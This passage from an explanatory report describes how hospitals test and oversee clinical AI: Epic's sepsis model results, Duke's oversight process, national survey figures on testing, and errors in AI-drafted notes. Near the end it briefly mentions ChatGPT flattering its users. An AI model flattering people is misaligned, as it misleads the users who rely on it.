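The model also flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. This alert burden matters because staff who keep answering false alarms may stop answering promptly.

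Epic's own tests had produced much better results. One common measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, which would be 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%.

One likely reason is that the model took antibiotic orders into account. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a model that reacts to those orders can look accurate by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect it. At Michigan, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

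### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. They tested both versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. The new version scored higher at every site, with 82% to 92% on the measure above, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one.

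All four systems had adjusted the new model to their own patients first, and it still behaved differently in each. The researchers worked out what alert threshold would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they counted at each site:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that would trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
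| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began in the first hour, without a blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that patients have on arrival than sepsis that begins during a hospital stay, which is harder to predict and more common at Michigan.

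Epic advises hospitals not to rely on first-hour scores until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. The model gave no usable warning for these patients. If they count as missed, the share of cases caught falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

The alert burden also depends on what a hospital counts. If it counts each flagged patient once, between one in eight and one in four develop sepsis. But a patient can trigger a new alert every 15 minutes. If the hospital counts every alert, and treats it as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a similar contrast elsewhere: 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of individual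 alerts were correct. A hospital can greatly reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

The study did not measure whether the new model reduces deaths. It also counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the doctors missed would not appear in its figures.

Epic's second version addressed several faults that outside researchers had found in the first, though their criticism may not have prompted the changes. The hospitals were slow to act. All four systems used the original model for live alerts until they switched to the new one, which Michigan did around November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published poor results for the original. Managers may have thought a weak alarm was better than none. Wong and colleagues say they could not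 test both versions silently, without showing staff the alerts, because the hospitals depended on them for patient care. A hospital can refuse a tool much more easily before its staff have built their routines around it.

### Duke Health's process, step by step

Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, has one of the best-documented procedures for making that decision. It calls the procedure Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight.

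The first step is registration, because a committee can't review a tool it doesn't know about, and a supplier can use an ordinary update to add AI to software the hospital already owns. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* applies to every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple rules that doctors have agreed among themselves.

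The team behind a new model tests it on past records. If the results are good, the model enters what *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* calls the silent evaluation phase, in which it runs on current patients but clinicians do not act on its output. Silent testing can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. For example, a nurse might take blood at 9 a.m. and the result might reach the computer at 11. If the old record shows only the 9 a.m. time, a test on that record will give the model the result two hours too early. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes silent tests of 12 models at Stanford and concludes that hospitals need this step, because the models' live performance differed from the earlier estimates.

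Before clinicians start using the tool, the team brings its evidence to another checkpoint. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft guide for tools on a fast track, suggests what that evidence might include:

- results on live data for safety, effectiveness and fairness, and a check against the charts of a small, representative group of patients
- an assessment of what false alarms, missed cases and invented output could do to patients
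- training materials, screenshots, and a fact sheet that users can consult
- a monitoring plan that says what the team will measure, how often, and when it would update or retire the tool.

Duke requires results from its own test environment even for tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator.

The oversight committee and three specialist subcommittees review the evidence, and the committee can approve the tool or hold it back. In *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, Hujber quotes the programme's director, Nicoleta Economou, as saying that if a tool "creates more risk than benefit, we do not move forward." The two chairs are the medical school's vice dean for data science and a senior health technology executive, so they have the standing to refuse a colleague's project, but they also have reasons to want AI at Duke to succeed.

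After launch, each tool has a named clinical owner and a named model owner who are accountable for it. The team reports back to the committee on the tool's accuracy, its effects on care and whether staff use it.

Probably the most useful requirement is that the team say in advance when it would retire the tool. Suppose the team behind a sepsis model agrees to withdraw it if fewer than one in ten flagged patients develops sepsis for three months running. If the rate then stays at 7% for three months, the team has to explain why it should be allowed to keep the tool. Without the agreement, someone else would have to convince colleagues used to the tool that 7% is too low. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) also recommends planning what staff will do instead if the hospital switches a tool off, since otherwise the disruption becomes a reason to leave it on.

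### How many tools has Duke stopped?

*A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Duke was managing 52 models in 2022. By March 2026 Duke had more than 100, including tools for summarising notes and writing to patients. But there is no public count of how many it refused, changed or withdrew. Microsoft's yearly totals have the same gap, and both cases are equally hard to judge from outside. Most accounts of Duke's process also come from people who run it.

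Another large health system did publish its results. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022) reports ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy a tool. In the paper, "retirement" means removing a tool that is no longer needed, as distinct from removing one that makes errors or performs badly, so only the decision not to deploy looks like a refusal. Tools already in use when the system set up its review went through a shorter process, which is understandable but means that the most established tools received less scrutiny.

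### How many American hospitals check

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and only 44% had tested them for bias, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

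The figures for 2024 are better. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI that year. Among these, the share that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 44% to 57%. The headline figure for bias testing is higher, at 74%, because it includes another 17% that had tested only some or a few models. That total was 73% the year before, so the improvement came mainly from hospitals testing more of their models, and few seem to have begun testing for the first time.

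The survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its information technology, and 21% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested the models for bias. About half of the hospitals did not reply. The researchers adjusted for the types of hospital that replied, but they could not adjust for the possibility that conscientious hospitals were more willing to reply.

Independent hospitals are falling behind:

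| Share that had tested all or most of their models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| More than 400 beds | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |

The gap in bias testing between hospitals in health systems and independent hospitals grew from 16 to 31 percentage points in one year. Money is part of the explanation. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test their models, as were hospitals that had built their own, according to Healthcare Dive.

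However, hospitals that belong to a health system may be doing less local testing than they appear to. The survey asked whether they had used data from "your hospital or health system". If a chain tested a model once on patients from all its hospitals, every one of them could answer yes, even a small rural hospital that had contributed few of the patients. For-profit hospitals reported the most bias testing of any group (83%), which might reflect real diligence or a few head offices answering for many sites.

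### Why a small hospital cannot simply copy Duke

Small hospitals lack staff for this work, and they also have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 admissions a year, and 40 of those patients develop sepsis. The model flags 24 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the hospital can't tell whether the model is mediocre or fairly good. If ten of the 40 patients are Black and the model flags six of them, the interval for that group runs from 31% to 83%, so the hospital could learn almost nothing about racial bias from a full year of testing.

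Pooling results would help more than another checklist. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that collects results for certain AI tools from many hospitals and reports back to each. A small hospital could see whether its results were unusual, and the pooled data could reveal a fault that no single hospital had enough cases to detect. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) describes the work of the Health AI Partnership, a programme linked to Duke that offers technical help and peer learning to clinics and hospitals that serve poorer patients.

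A smaller organisation can still assess AI tools carefully before buying them. At Bryan Health, five groups covering clinical care, security, law, quality and data each have a 12-question assessment, and a central group decides which proposals need all five assessments. Joyce and colleagues report that Bryan is still working out how to monitor tools after launch.

Even a large test would miss some bias. Several health algorithms have used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. People who had trouble getting care cost less, so the algorithms underestimated their needs. A hospital that checked such an algorithm against its own spending records would find it accurate. To find the bias, it would have to compare the scores with something closer to illness, such as later emergency admissions, though even those depend partly on who can get to a hospital.

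### What clinicians and patients can do

A doctor who examines a patient and finds nothing wrong can override a sepsis alert. With the new model at Michigan's threshold, about 87 of every 100 flagged patients would not develop sepsis, so overriding the alert would usually be right. But people can trust software too much, particularly when its output is worded confidently, so a hospital cannot assume that its doctors will correct the software's mistakes.

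Staff at Duke can also report problems with AI through the ordinary system for patient safety reports, which is getting a flag to show that AI may have played a part. A clinician who understands AI then joins the tool's two owners in investigating, and they record the cause, severity and remedy. Staff can send other complaints, such as that a tool slows everyone down, to a separate inbox. Reporting this way adds little work for staff, which is important on a busy ward.

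But reporting still depends on someone suspecting the software. Raj Ratwani, who directs a research centre on human factors at MedStar Health, called his own organisation's similar mechanism "a weak solution", because staff may blame a problem on something else (Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026)). If a sepsis model gives a patient a low score and the nurse checks the patient less often, whoever files the report will probably write that the nurse was late. Regular tests of the tool, which MedStar is planning, would not depend on anyone suspecting it.

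Patients are in a weaker position. They and their families are often the first to notice harm in a hospital, but Joyce and colleagues point out that most clinical AI is invisible to them. ChatGPT's users could read the flattery and complain about it within days, whereas a patient with a low sepsis score sees only that no doctor came. Patients can hardly refuse a score they don't know about, but they can refuse a tool that needs their cooperation, such as one that records a conversation, if the hospital asks them first.

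Whether a report reaches the developer depends on who built the tool. If Duke built it, the model owner may work in the same building. For bought software, Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals insist on a defined channel for safety concerns and on notice of any update that could affect patients. Nobody has published figures on how many reports suppliers receive or what they change in response.

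Suppliers may also have little to lose by responding slowly. Ratwani said that contracts for electronic records typically protect the supplier from liability and leave the hospital responsible, and he sees the same happening with AI. The supplier is then in much the same position as the team that bore only 5% of the harm from its ranking tool. A large hospital could negotiate a contract that shares liability for faults the supplier knew about, but a small independent hospital probably could not.

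### AI that writes the notes

Hospitals are now adopting tools that are harder to test than a sepsis score. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and similar tools draft replies to patients' messages. Joyce and colleagues add that a general-purpose language model may be used differently each time someone opens it, so the hospital has to decide which uses to test and allow.

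There is no single correct note to compare an AI scribe's draft with. Ratwani said MedStar's evaluations of AI scribes found several errors in each consultation, and he called the number of errors and potential safety issues with new AI tools "staggering". Some drafts left out critical information that the patient and doctor had discussed, and others included things they should not have. He did not say how many of the errors could have hurt someone, and errors can range in seriousness from a misspelt street name to a missing allergy.

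Hospitals usually rely on doctors to read and correct AI drafts. In simulations that Ratwani described, physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained an error, and 75% of the physicians missed it. If doctors at work did no better, three out of four faulty drafts would go out uncorrected. They might do better with their own patients, whom they know, or worse at the end of a long day.

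Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch in an AI-drafted note, because the draft reads well without the missing sentence. To catch one, the doctor has to remember the conversation without relying on the draft, though saving doctors that effort is much of the reason hospitals buy the tool.

Duke researchers have developed SCRIBE, a structured method for evaluating these tools, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models*. A hospital could also test the tool and the doctor together by having actors play patients, planting a few errors in the drafts, and counting how many the doctor misses. If the doctor misses most of them, the hospital should not count that review as a safeguard when it decides whether to buy the tool.

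Patients could help check AI-drafted notes more than they can help check a sepsis score, because they took part in the conversation and, in the United States, can usually read the note online afterwards. A line at the top saying that AI drafted the note, with a button for reporting mistakes, would help them tell the hospital about errors. Some patients are too ill to check or don't read English well, so the hospital would still need to examine a sample of those patients' notes itself.
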